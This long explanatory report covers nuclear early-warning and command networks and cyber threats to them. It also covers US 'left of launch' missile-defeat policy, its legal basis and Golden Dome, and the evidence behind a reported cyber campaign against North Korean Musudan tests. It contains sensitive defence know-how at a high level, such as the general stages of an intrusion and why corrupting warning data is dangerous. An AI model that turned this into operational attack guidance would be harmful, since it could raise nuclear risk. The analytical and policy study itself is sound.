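# Cyber operations against nuclear early-warning systems and AI-enabled "left of launch" attacks

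## How do nuclear early-warning and command networks work?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. The early-warning part detects missile launches and judges whether an attack is under way. The rest of the network carries that judgement to the leaders who can order the use of nuclear weapons, and carries their orders to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. Much of NC3 depends on computers and data links, so rivals have reason to try to break in. The United States also openly reserves the right to stop an opponent's missiles before launch, which its military calls acting "left of launch".

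Most of what outsiders know about these networks concerns the United States, which publishes more about its own than other nuclear powers do about theirs. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard the US network must meet as "always/never". A presidential order must always get through, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever fire or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. An intruder could threaten either requirement, and the two are in tension because each added check against an unauthorised launch could also delay an authorised one.

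### Five functions and some 250 systems

The Pentagon divides the work of NC3 into five functions:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and foreign forces, including warning of missile launches.
- Planning: preparing and revising options for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
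- Force direction: carrying out decisions to use, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training and maintaining the forces.

In a crisis, Cortino and Murphy expect these to blur together as officials race the clock and try to reconcile conflicting reports.

Nobody designed the US network as a whole. It began in the 1950s with a line of radars to detect Soviet bombers, gained missile-warning radars by 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s, and had its last big upgrade in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. That estimate is uncertain, since the *Defense Primer* (2025), published eight months earlier, gave 204, and the difference more likely comes from how systems were counted than from new ones being built. In *Artificial Intelligence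 and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, puts the Air Force's share at over 100 and adds that even the fullest descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear ones.

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that US nuclear early-warning and command systems will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034: $78 billion for early warning, $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. About half, $79 billion, would pay for modernisation, including a much larger fleet of satellites to detect and track missiles. The projection excludes cost overruns, which the office estimates separately at $129 billion across all US nuclear programmes. Modernisation also changes the networks an intruder might target. Cortino and Murphy note that the newer communications rely on internet-like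 networks and digital services, which may lack testing under wartime conditions.

### From launch to order

According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the US coast might take half that. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, reconstructed the US response to the longer flight in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The approximate times below come from his reconstruction.

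| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket's hot plume and transmits the data |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
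| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missile in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives a decision and proves his or her identity with codes |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and ready their weapons |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

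The satellite at the start of this chain senses the heat from a ballistic missile's engines, which burn for four to seven minutes by Blair's account. A ground station turns the raw signal into a report. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the procedure that Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, set out in 2011. Hayes's institute obtained a redacted copy of the instruction under freedom-of-information law, and newer equipment has probably replaced some of what it describes. The instruction separates three tasks. Detection means picking a real event out of background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. Notification means sending the result to the command centres.

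The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, assesses any attack on North America. Strategic Command receives the same data and can take over assessment from a regional command that is unable to provide it. If the data lines or central computers fail, sensor crews report by voice in a fixed format.

The leaders' conference that follows is a telephone or video call to inform the president, who alone can authorise a launch and needs nobody's agreement. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the time of launch, the chosen option, codes to unlock the weapons and codes to prove that the message is genuine. Crews compare these authentication codes with codes they already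 hold.

Published accounts disagree about when radar data enters the warning process. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, the president has joined the call and heard the options before any radar detects the missile. These accounts may describe different alerts. Hayes reproduces figures from the 1980s that show several tiers of conference, from routine ones about any missile event to a handful that assessed a serious threat. Officers could plausibly start the calls on satellite data and wait for radar before treating the attack as confirmed. But if Blair is right, a false satellite report could reach a president before radar could contradict it.

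### Second strike, and how much of the hurry is real

Blair's timeline leaves the president about seven minutes to deliberate. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. The lowest estimate, in Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, is two to three minutes at best, once officials have ruled out a false alarm and reserved enough time to launch.

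All of these figures concern "launch under attack", which means firing the land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. A president can instead rely on a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends on the ability to carry one out, because an opponent who could destroy every weapon in a first strike would have no retaliation to fear. Submarines at sea are the main way to preserve that ability, since an attacker cannot easily find them. In Blair's sequence, they begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first warheads have landed.

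In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) also judge US nuclear forces highly survivable. They stress that a president can always wait and gather more information, though in some circumstances waiting could leave the country worse off. They worry that the president might lose contact with the forces in a large attack, since a second strike needs a surviving leader and a working link as well as surviving weapons. The United States keeps airborne command posts and relay aircraft for that reason. Chambers and colleagues want the network strong enough that no apparent weakness in it could tempt an enemy to strike first or push a president to launch early. An intruder might therefore increase the pressure on a leader by creating serious doubt about the links, without interfering with any missiles.

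### Two kinds of sensor, two kinds of mission

Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's burning engine, while a radar detects radio waves reflected off the missile. Sunlight on high cloud might cause a false alarm in the satellite, and a signal-processing fault might cause one in the radar, but a single natural cause is unlikely to produce the same false missile in both, on the same path and at the right times.

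Confirming an attack takes time, which commanders do not always have. Short-range missiles in a regional war may land within minutes, so US commanders there follow a doctrine that the 2011 instruction calls "assured" warning, in which they accept more false reports to get the fastest possible warning. For an attack on North America, the priority is reversed, and the instruction repeatedly requires that warning be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks this is wishful because real information usually arrives degraded. The instruction itself states that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

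Fast regional warning and cautious strategic warning use the same satellites and much of the same ground equipment. This is an example of entanglement, the use of the same sensors, links or bases for nuclear and conventional missions. Most US NC3 systems support both kinds of mission, according to an official audit quoted by Saltini and colleagues, and the hardened satellites that would carry nuclear orders also serve conventional forces. Sharing saves money and gives conventional commanders better equipment. But an enemy who interferes with a warning satellite to win a regional missile battle also interferes with the system Washington uses to detect a nuclear attack.

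### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia, like the United States, runs a large network with Cold War roots, but it has few working warning satellites. *Early warning*, a reference page by the analyst Pavel Podvig, lists six current-generation satellites launched since 2015, of which four may have been working in January 2026. Four should be enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full planned set of ten. The number working is uncertain because outsiders infer a satellite's health from its orbital manoeuvres, and estimates at the turn of 2026 went as low as one.

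The Washington Times (2025), citing the Pentagon's annual study of Chinese forces, reported that China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. The Pentagon believes that China is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it fire on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could apply dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think that China probably does not require it. The Chinese technical papers they read favour merging data from many sensors, often with machine learning, into a single rapid assessment. This can smooth out the errors of individual sensors, but it also makes it harder for an officer to check whether the radar alone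 detected anything. Richter and Tom stress that the secrecy around the Chinese system rules out high confidence.

India and Pakistan run smaller, more centralised networks under collective bodies headed by their prime ministers. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries have less infrastructure overall and keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises the concern that losing one site could disable much of the network.

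### What an intruder can do

US law requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year. In the defence act for 2022, Congress also ordered an independent review of cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use.

A cyber operation against such a network can steal information, disable a system, or corrupt what a system reports. Stealing information, such as a radar's performance data or a warning centre's procedures, is espionage. It leaves the network running as before, so the owner may never notice. The other two are attacks. Disabling a system, so that a screen goes blank or a message never arrives, is usually noticed, although operators may at first take it for an ordinary fault. Corrupting a system's reports can make operators see a missile that does not exist or miss one that does. This is the hardest of the three to achieve, because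 the false data must agree with everything else the operators can check. It is also the most dangerous in a warning system, because the system is useful only if people believe it.

Spying and attack differ in their effects but use much the same methods. Both require an exploit, a means of using a flaw in software, hardware or configuration to gain access. The intruder then has to learn the layout of the network, obtain the permissions of a trusted user and keep a way back in. Only the last step differs, and access that lets someone copy a file will often let them delete or alter it too. Spying is also the natural preparation for sabotage, since an intruder must study how a warning display behaves before they can falsify it convincingly.

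A defender who finds an intruder can therefore see the access but has to guess at the purpose. Destructive code already in place suggests an attack, and so does a foothold in a machine that holds nothing worth reading. The second clue is seldom available in NC3, because almost everything in it is useful to a rival's intelligence service, which would want to know how well the radars work in peacetime as much as in a crisis. Even a correct guess may not stay correct, since an intruder who came to spy can later bring in new tools through the same opening. A thorough investigation is also unlikely to finish within the half hour that a missile takes to arrive. Entanglement makes the purpose harder still to judge, because someone who wanted only the conventional traffic on a shared satellite link could leave the same traces as someone looking for the nuclear orders.

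## What is a left-of-launch operation?

A left-of-launch operation is carried out before a missile is fired, to prevent the launch or make it fail. The term comes from the way military planners picture a missile attack, as a timeline running from left to right with the launch in the middle. To the right of the launch is the missile's flight, when radars track it and interceptors try to hit it. Left-of-launch operations can include bombing as well as cyberattacks. Patrycja Bazylczyk, a missile-defence analyst interviewed by The Washington Times (2025), gave strikes on launchers, jamming of communications and infiltration of a missile factory as examples.

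### From the factory to the launch pad

| Stage | What the missile's owner is doing | What an attacker could try |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Buying parts, building and testing | Sabotaging the factory or its supply of parts; bombing the plant |
| Storage | Keeping missiles in depots and garrisons | Striking the depots |
| Deployment | Moving mobile launchers into the field | Finding and striking the launchers; jamming their communications |
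| Preparation | Readying the missile to fire | Striking it where it stands; a cyber operation against the launch controls |
| Order to fire | Sending the order through the command network | Jamming or a cyber operation against that network; striking command posts |

Physical attacks on missiles before launch date back to the Second World War, when Allied aircraft destroyed German V-1 flying bombs on their launchers and attacked the factories that made them, according to a history by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces hunting Iraq's Scud missiles learned how hard it is to find launchers on the ground. Israel had more success in June 2025 and released videos of its aircraft blowing up Iranian mobile missiles before crews could fire them.

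The newer methods are non-kinetic, meaning that they work without physical destruction by impact or explosion. Jamming and cyber operations are the main ones.

An attacker who targets a missile at the factory can work quietly for years, but cannot know whether anyone would ever have fired it. Once the missile is on the launch pad, its owner's purpose is much clearer, but the attacker may have only minutes to act. Cyber operations are meant to take effect in those last minutes, but the attacker usually has to gain access to the network long before. Most of the legal problems with left-of-launch operations come from this gap between gaining access and causing the effect.

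### The cost of catching missiles

The idea entered US policy debates largely as a way to cut the cost of missile defence. On 5 November 2014 the heads of the Navy and the Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Raymond Odierno, sent a memorandum to Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel. The naval news service USNI News (2015) obtained a copy. Greenert and Odierno warned that missile threats were outpacing US defences and that regional commanders wanted more protection than the services could supply. They called the existing strategy "unsustainable" and asked for a cheaper one that would include left-of-launch and other non-kinetic means.

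Admiral William Gortney, who had taken part in the talks behind the memorandum, explained it to a House subcommittee in March 2015. By then he led NORAD and US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. He said that "shooting a rocket down with a rocket" was very expensive and wore out the few ships and batteries able to do it. Regional commanders had asked for about 44 missile-defence ships a year from 2012 to 2014, and 77 for 2016. The Navy had 33 in April 2016.

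Hagel was not persuaded and replied that a review had found the current policy sound, but he accepted an update to an older study of how much missile defence the military needed (Reuters, carried in Lincoln Daily News, *Pentagon plans hard look at missile*, 2015).

Gortney made the case again a year later in *USNORTHCOM and NORAD Posture Statement* (2016), telling the Senate that the United States should be able to defeat missiles before launch as well as in flight. He wrote that the Missile Defense Agency was working on technology to do this by non-kinetic methods once there were signs that a launch was imminent. The next day he told the House, in a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *The Missile Defeat Posture and Strategy of the United States* (2017), that the aim was to attack a missile at every stage, including on its launcher, "provided we have the rules of engagement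 to do that". A member then asked what intelligence a president would need to order such an attack, and whether US forces could carry one out that day. Gortney deferred both answers to a closed session. His testimony shows that the United States wanted the capability and was funding research, but not whether it had one that worked.

The growing size of missile attacks has since strengthened the argument. In September 2025, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, pointed to the salvos of more than a hundred missiles in the fighting between Israel and Iran. Large salvos can exhaust a defender's interceptors, so stopping some missiles before launch would help. Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles at a defender who has 80 interceptors, fires at most one at each missile and hits nine times out of ten. The defender stops 72, and 28 get through. If an earlier operation prevents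 30 of the missiles from being launched, the defender can engage the other 70, and only 7 get through. If the defender had 100 interceptors, the same operation would only cut the number that get through from 10 to 7.

Karako, Payne and colleagues point out in a 2017 CSIS essay collection that left-of-launch operations may not cost less than additional interceptors, because the attacker needs intelligence, surveillance and strike forces to find and stop missiles on the ground. US doctrine from 2012 called destroying missiles before launch the best missile defence, but General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned a year later that offensive action could only thin out an attack. Karako concludes that such operations can supplement interceptors but cannot replace them.

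Left-of-launch operations also depend on warning, and modern missiles, whether mobile or in silos, leave an attacker little time to act. Gortney told the Senate that North Korea's road-mobile missile removed most of the signs that US forces had relied on before a launch. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, also interviewed by The Washington Times, was more hopeful about mobile missiles because sensors can follow the signs a launcher gives off when it leaves its garrison. He thought solid-fuel missiles in silos, such as China's, would be harder to catch in preparation. Gortney was comparing mobile missiles with older rockets that crews assembled in the open, while Peters was comparing them with missiles that sit ready to fire.

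### The Pentagon's report of May 2017

The Department of Defense's *Declaratory Policy, Concept of Operations, and Employment Guidelines for Left-of-Launch Capability*, dated 10 May 2017, is the fullest public statement of US policy. Congress demanded the paper in the defence act for 2017. It has about three pages of public text and a classified annex. It came out a year later because the group Protect Democracy sued for records about military planning on North Korea and passed the paper to The Daily Beast.

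The Pentagon divides left-of-launch operations by whether a war has begun. Before a conflict, an operation that amounts to a use of force "likely would require the President's approval" as an act of national or collective self-defence. The paper adds that the decision to carry out such an operation must be made at the highest levels of government because it could start a war.

During an armed conflict, the same operations become part of the fighting, and a regional commander may be able to order them under authority from the president or the defence secretary. The Pentagon regards missile factories, storage sites, launchers and command equipment as generally lawful targets in wartime. Its wartime plan looks much like an ordinary air campaign, with attacks on missiles and their supporting systems, suppression of air defences, and fighters to escort the bombers and clear the skies of enemy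 aircraft. Non-kinetic attack is one part of the plan. According to the paper, even a plan that uses all of these will not be fully effective.

For operations before a conflict, the Pentagon claims a right to act against an "imminent" missile attack on the United States, its allies or its partners. A later passage adds "other important U.S. interests", without explaining what those are. To judge whether an attack is imminent, officials should consider:

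- how much time remains to act, and whether waiting risks losing a limited chance to prevent widespread harm;
- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- its likely scale and the damage it would do;
- whether there will be other chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

The last five closely follow a list that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published in 2012. He wrote it for attacks by terrorists and other non-state armed groups. The Pentagon applied it to missiles in general, including those of governments.

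The list sets no threshold and gives its factors no weights. It does not require that a crew has fuelled the missile or that a leader has given an order. This matters most for nuclear missiles, because the damage would be enormous however unlikely the attack. Given the same thin evidence, a president who gave most weight to scale and to the fear of missing the last chance to act could call an attack imminent, while one who gave most weight to probability could wait.

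The requirement for presidential approval covers only operations that amount to a use of force. The Pentagon argues that defending against an imminent attack takes preparation "well before that threat materializes", and that some of this preparation, such as gathering intelligence and developing capabilities for later use, would "not necessarily" count as force under the United Nations Charter. It also promises to give the president the option of "left-of-launch actions" that fall short of force, and to develop and deploy the means for them. It does not explain what these actions are or who approves them, though other US rules on cyber operations may cover them.

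The public text refers only to "kinetic or non-kinetic measures" and does not use the word "cyber". C4ISRNET, a defence-technology news site, reported that military doctrine released less than three weeks earlier did list cyberspace operations among the means of countering missiles before and after launch. Newspapers had also reported that spring on an alleged US cyber campaign against North Korean missile tests. Vipin Narang, a nuclear strategy expert then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Daily Beast that the policy "would certainly include" cyberattacks on a missile's guidance or command system. His reading is sensible, but it depends on the usual meaning of "non-kinetic", since the public text describes no cyber method, target or past operation.

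Censors blacked out almost all of the annex but left its list of acronyms, which includes three that the public list lacks: ICBM (intercontinental ballistic missile), SCG (security classification guide) and SPMD ("Special Program for Missile Defeat"). The mention of ICBMs suggests the secret pages discuss long-range missiles of the kind that carry nuclear warheads. The special programme's name does not show what it involves.

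### Does preparing access count as self-defence?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence against an armed attack. These rules still apply when a state uses code instead of bombs. Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, start from the premise that the law governs any use of force, whatever the means. O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, agrees that both articles apply to defensive cyber operations, but notes that states wrote them with physical weapons in mind.

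Some lawyers think a state may use force only once an attack has happened. Others, including US government lawyers, accept force against an attack that is about to happen. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes how the United States and Britain have argued for a broader idea of imminence, with support from Bethlehem's 2012 list. On one such view, a state may act in the last window in which it can still defend itself. The first item on the Pentagon's list relies on the same reasoning.

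The last window for an air strike may stay open until the missile is on its launcher, but an attacker who waits that long to start a cyber operation will probably have no way in. Critics can therefore object that the last-window argument sets no natural limit on how early a state may act. If the need for early access justifies early action, a launch could count as "imminent" years in advance.

The Pentagon's answer is to separate preparation from attack. It treats intelligence-gathering and weapons development as continuous activities that need no imminent threat to justify them, so only the final act of disabling a missile requires one. This distinction works well when a team writes code in its own laboratory or copies a radar manual from a foreign server, but less well when the code is already inside another country's launch controls. The phrase "developing capabilities" is vague enough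 to include such code, even though a single command could then turn preparation into attack. Sabotaging parts in a factory is even harder to defend, because it isn't intelligence-gathering and a doctored part could destroy a missile during a test, when no attack is imminent.

The target country can use the same legal reasoning. Hayward (2017), in *Evaluating the "Imminence" of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*, considers when a state may use force to forestall a cyber attack, and looks for the last possible window to do so in the development and launch of cyber weapons. A government that found foreign code in its missile command network could ask whether its own window was closing. Washington will find it harder to deny that government the same latitude if it claims a broader standard for itself.

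Recent practice has not settled the matter. Israeli officials justified their June 2025 strikes on Iran mainly by citing its nuclear programme, and the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* treats this as a better legal argument for acting first than the broader threat from Iran. But those were air strikes that Israel publicly defended. A government that keeps its cyber operations secret offers no legal justification for others to accept or reject, so its practice does little to clarify the rule.

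### Golden Dome

Most experts who read the 2017 paper for The Daily Beast thought it was about North Korea, and perhaps Iran, but they still worried about what it could lead to. Narang called it an "unholy marriage" of missile defence and counterforce, which means attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their control systems rather than its cities. Catherine Dill of the Middlebury Institute worried more that other states would try to match the capability.

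President Trump then widened the list of possible targets. His executive order of 27 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), called for a missile shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The first two terms include Russia and China. The order directed the Pentagon to plan for capabilities "to defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase", the first minutes of powered flight. A separate clause called for non-kinetic capabilities to support the interceptors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) referred to defeating "salvoes" before launch. The project is now known as Golden Dome.

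Officials have confirmed that left-of-launch operations are part of the plan but have explained little else. Whiting said in September 2025 that he wanted to move the point of engagement earlier in a missile's flight "and eventually left of launch". At the same conference, Lieutenant General Sean Farrell of US Special Operations Command said his forces were already working on the problem. When asked how the shield would use such operations, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, replied, "Can't talk about it." In April 2026 he listed left-of-launch action for a Senate subcommittee alongside interceptors and directed-energy weapons (The Washington Times, 2026). He also said artificial intelligence would help link the separate systems, though he did not connect it to left of launch in particular.

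How much of the effort will go to left of launch is unclear. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute expected it to be part of the design but said in late 2025 that outsiders did not yet know how large a part. The budget does little to clarify this, since even estimates of the total differ. Guetlein puts the programme at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system that did everything in the order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon has refused the office's requests for briefings.

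The same article reports that Guetlein gave the first public outline of the plan in September 2026. By 2028, the Pentagon intends to connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. By 2035, it would add newer technologies, such as directed energy and better sensors. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on command software and the links that carry data from sensors to weapons. Left-of-launch operations would need similar links, because a report that a launcher has left its garrison is useful only if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it.

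Physical strikes would also need foreign bases. Melissa Dalton, a former Pentagon official, argued in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026) that left-of-launch options depend on allies granting access, basing and overflight. She asked whether a defence policy centred on the Western Hemisphere would weaken those options. Cyber operations may depend less on nearby bases, which could make them more attractive if the United States pulls forces back.

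The executive order also commits the United States to guaranteeing its own ability to launch a second strike. A reliable means of stopping Russian or Chinese missiles before launch would threaten those countries' ability to do the same. At the April 2026 hearing, Marc Berkowitz, the assistant defence secretary for space policy, rejected the usual objection that this would be destabilising. He said that stability could not depend on leaving American society open to retaliation, and that Moscow and Beijing had never accepted such vulnerability for themselves.

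## Has a cyber operation ever stopped a missile or entered a nuclear command network?

No public evidence shows that a cyber operation has ever stopped a nuclear-armed missile, or that an intruder has reached the systems that carry a nuclear power's launch warnings and launch orders. The evidence for some related claims is better. US officials have told reporters that cyber operations disabled Iranian launch computers in 2019 and helped keep Iran from firing anti-aircraft missiles in 2025. Years before those operations, a computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.

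In the table below, "documented" means the party responsible has acknowledged the event or outsiders have examined the evidence. "Credibly reported" means officials or other insiders told established news organisations about it but released no proof that others could check. "Alleged" covers accusations by a rival government and conclusions drawn from results alone.

| Case | Did it happen? | Did it work? |
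|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet worm in Iran's enrichment plant, discovered in 2010 | Documented | Damage documented; length of the delay disputed |
| US campaign against North Korean missile tests, from 2014 | Credibly reported | Alleged |
| US sabotage of Iranian missile parts, reported in 2019 | Credibly reported | Unknown |
| US operation against Iranian launch computers, June 2019 | Credibly reported | Credibly reported; Iran denies it |
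| Israeli strikes on Iranian launchers, June 2025 | Documented | Documented, but mainly physical |
| US operation against Iranian air defences, June 2025 | Credibly reported | Credibly reported |
| US break-in at China's National Time Service Center, reported in October 2025 | Alleged | Alleged |
| US operations against Iranian sensors and communications, 2026 | Documented | Claimed by the US military |
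| Breach of a US Air Force cloud system, reported in November 2026 | Credibly reported | No known effect on missile warning |

### The reported campaign against North Korea

Most of what the public knows about the North Korean case comes from The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), by David Sanger and William Broad. It reported that President Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme, hoping to sabotage test launches in their opening seconds. Obama had concluded that ordinary missile defence could not protect the United States. The country had spent $300 billion on it since the 1950s, but its interceptors in Alaska and California had failed 56% of their flight tests under near-perfect conditions.

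Sanger and Broad interviewed officials from two administrations and found military documents that praised the new approach, some of which presented North Korea as an urgent target. After talks with the government, they agreed to withhold details that might help North Korea defend itself. Their main evidence that the campaign worked was that 88% of the flight tests of one missile, the Musudan, had failed. "By most accounts," they wrote, the US programme had "accentuated the failures".

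Lin and Zegart, in *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*, describe the whole story as a conclusion the reporters drew from the failure rate. That description fits the claim about the campaign's effect, but it is a little unfair to the reporting on the campaign's existence, which was based on interviews and documents. The reporters' April 2017 follow-up, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, said that even people inside US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) found it nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused any particular failure.

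The Musudan is a truck-carried missile based on the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s. It has a range of at least 2,500 km and could probably threaten the US base on Guam. 38 North's *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016) counts seven failures in eight known flights, all in 2016, which is the source of the 88% failure rate.

The number of failed Musudan tests is uncertain. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)* lists four failures in April and May, then two launches on 21 June. The first June missile broke up after 150 km, which North Korea said was deliberate, and the second climbed to 1,000 km and came down 400 km away. Two more missiles failed in October. US Strategic Command presumed that they were Musudans, but nobody has confirmed it. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile analyst quoted in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *N. Korea's failed missile tests could have involved KN-08*,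 was not persuaded, because satellite images showed much larger burn scars at the launch site than earlier Musudan tests had left. If the first June launch counts as a failure, the record is five failures in six launches without the October missiles and seven in eight with them. A United Nations report cited by The Washington Times (2017) gave six failures, which matches neither count.

The campaign looks much less effective when all North Korean missiles are counted. *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (Lewis, 2017) uses a colleague's database to count 66 missiles launched from 2014 onwards, of which 51 succeeded. Twelve of the 15 failures involved four systems that North Korea had never tested before. The older Scud and Nodong missiles, which North Korea would use against US forces in South Korea and Japan, mostly worked. If the United States was attacking the whole arsenal,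 it had little success against the missiles that North Korea was most likely to fire in a war.

### Design faults and haste

The main rival explanation for the missile's failures appeared nine months before the sabotage story, in rocket engineer John Schilling's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (38 North, 2016). North Korea had stretched the Soviet design by two or three metres to hold more fuel. It was building from Russian blueprints without Russian materials or technicians, and any original Soviet parts it had were at least 40 years old. Schilling had seen rocket engines fail simply because the manufacturer moved production from England to Ireland.

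Haste made this worse. Engineers need at least several months to find out why a rocket failed and fix the fault, but North Korea tried again less than two weeks after the first Musudan failure. Schilling thought this almost guaranteed more failures. The Lowy Institute's *North Korea's missile tests keep failing, and the reason is politics* (June 2016) gave the same explanation and concluded that the country's leaders must have overruled their engineers.

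Early American rockets also failed often. In 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), Schilling recalled that the Vanguard satellite rocket failed on its first flight and exploded on six of the next seven, the same record attributed to the Musudan. The Atlas, an early intercontinental missile, failed on five of its first seven flights. Lewis says the Redstone failed in nine of its first ten launches but later earned the nickname "Old Reliable".

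Those who suspected sabotage used very different figures. The Times follow-up put the usual failure rate for developmental flights at 5 to 10%, and noted that North Korea's record had worsened with experience, while most countries' records improve. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* cited a 13% failure rate for Russia's missiles of the same type.

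Neither set of comparisons is a fair sample. Schilling and Lewis chose American rockets that were famous for failing. The Russian figure describes a missile built by the industry that designed it, and North Korea's good early record came from simpler missiles, largely copies of Soviet designs. The Musudan was modified from a more demanding missile and built by people who had never flown one. Its natural failure rate was probably much closer to Vanguard's than to the Russian missile's, but nobody knows whether it was 60% or 80%.

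### How much can seven failures prove?

That uncertainty greatly affects how strongly the launch record points to sabotage. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the record would be under each explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage raises the chance of failure on each launch to 85%. The probability of exactly seven failures in eight launches is then 8 × 0.85⁷ × 0.15, or about 38%. For a missile that naturally fails 60% of the time, the probability is 8 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4, or about 9%, so seven failures are about four times as likely under sabotage. But for a missile that naturally fails 80% of the time, the probability is about 34%, and the record hardly favours sabotage.

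| Assumed natural failure rate | Seven failures in eight: how many times likelier under sabotage | Five failures in six: how many times likelier under sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (the figure for Russia) | About 88,000 | About 2,000 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.15 | 1.02 |

These ratios multiply the odds a person gave to sabotage before looking at the tests. Someone who had put the chance of effective sabotage at 20% would raise it to 52% if the natural failure rate was 60%, but only to 22% if it was 80%. Leaving out the two doubtful October launches would reduce those figures to 35% and 20%. Someone who trusted the Russian figure would be almost certain that something unusual was happening, though the cause might still be bad workmanship.

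The calculation also treats each launch as an independent trial, which makes the case for sabotage look stronger than it is. North Korea launched four of the failed missiles within about six weeks, too quickly to correct a serious fault, so a single flaw could have destroyed all four. It is impossible to tell from the failures alone whether sabotage caused them. Examining the wreckage might help, but most of it fell into the sea or stayed in North Korean hands.

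### Could anyone have hacked a Musudan?

Some engineers doubted that the missile had anything to hack. Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *COULD CYBER ATTACKS DEFEAT NORTH KOREAN MISSILE TESTS?*, point out that the Scud's guidance system is a mechanical device with no software, similar to the one in Germany's V-2 rocket. If the Musudan kept the R-27's original guidance, it probably had no guidance software either. If North Korea had fitted a modern computer instead, an attacker would have needed to know its software and insert malicious code undetected, a combination Schiller and Hayes found hard to believe.

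Schilling objected that the parts of a missile that can explode are probably not under software control, and that a saboteur would not want an explosion at the launch site anyway, because it leaves engineers with film and wreckage to study. A careful saboteur would prefer small defects that appear far out at sea. Schilling thought that factories and test data made better targets than the missile itself, and that successful interference might look from outside like an unusually long period of ground testing. North Korea's KN-08 fitted that description, since it appeared as a mock-up in 2012 and had no successful ground test until 2016, but Schilling did not claim that sabotage was the reason.

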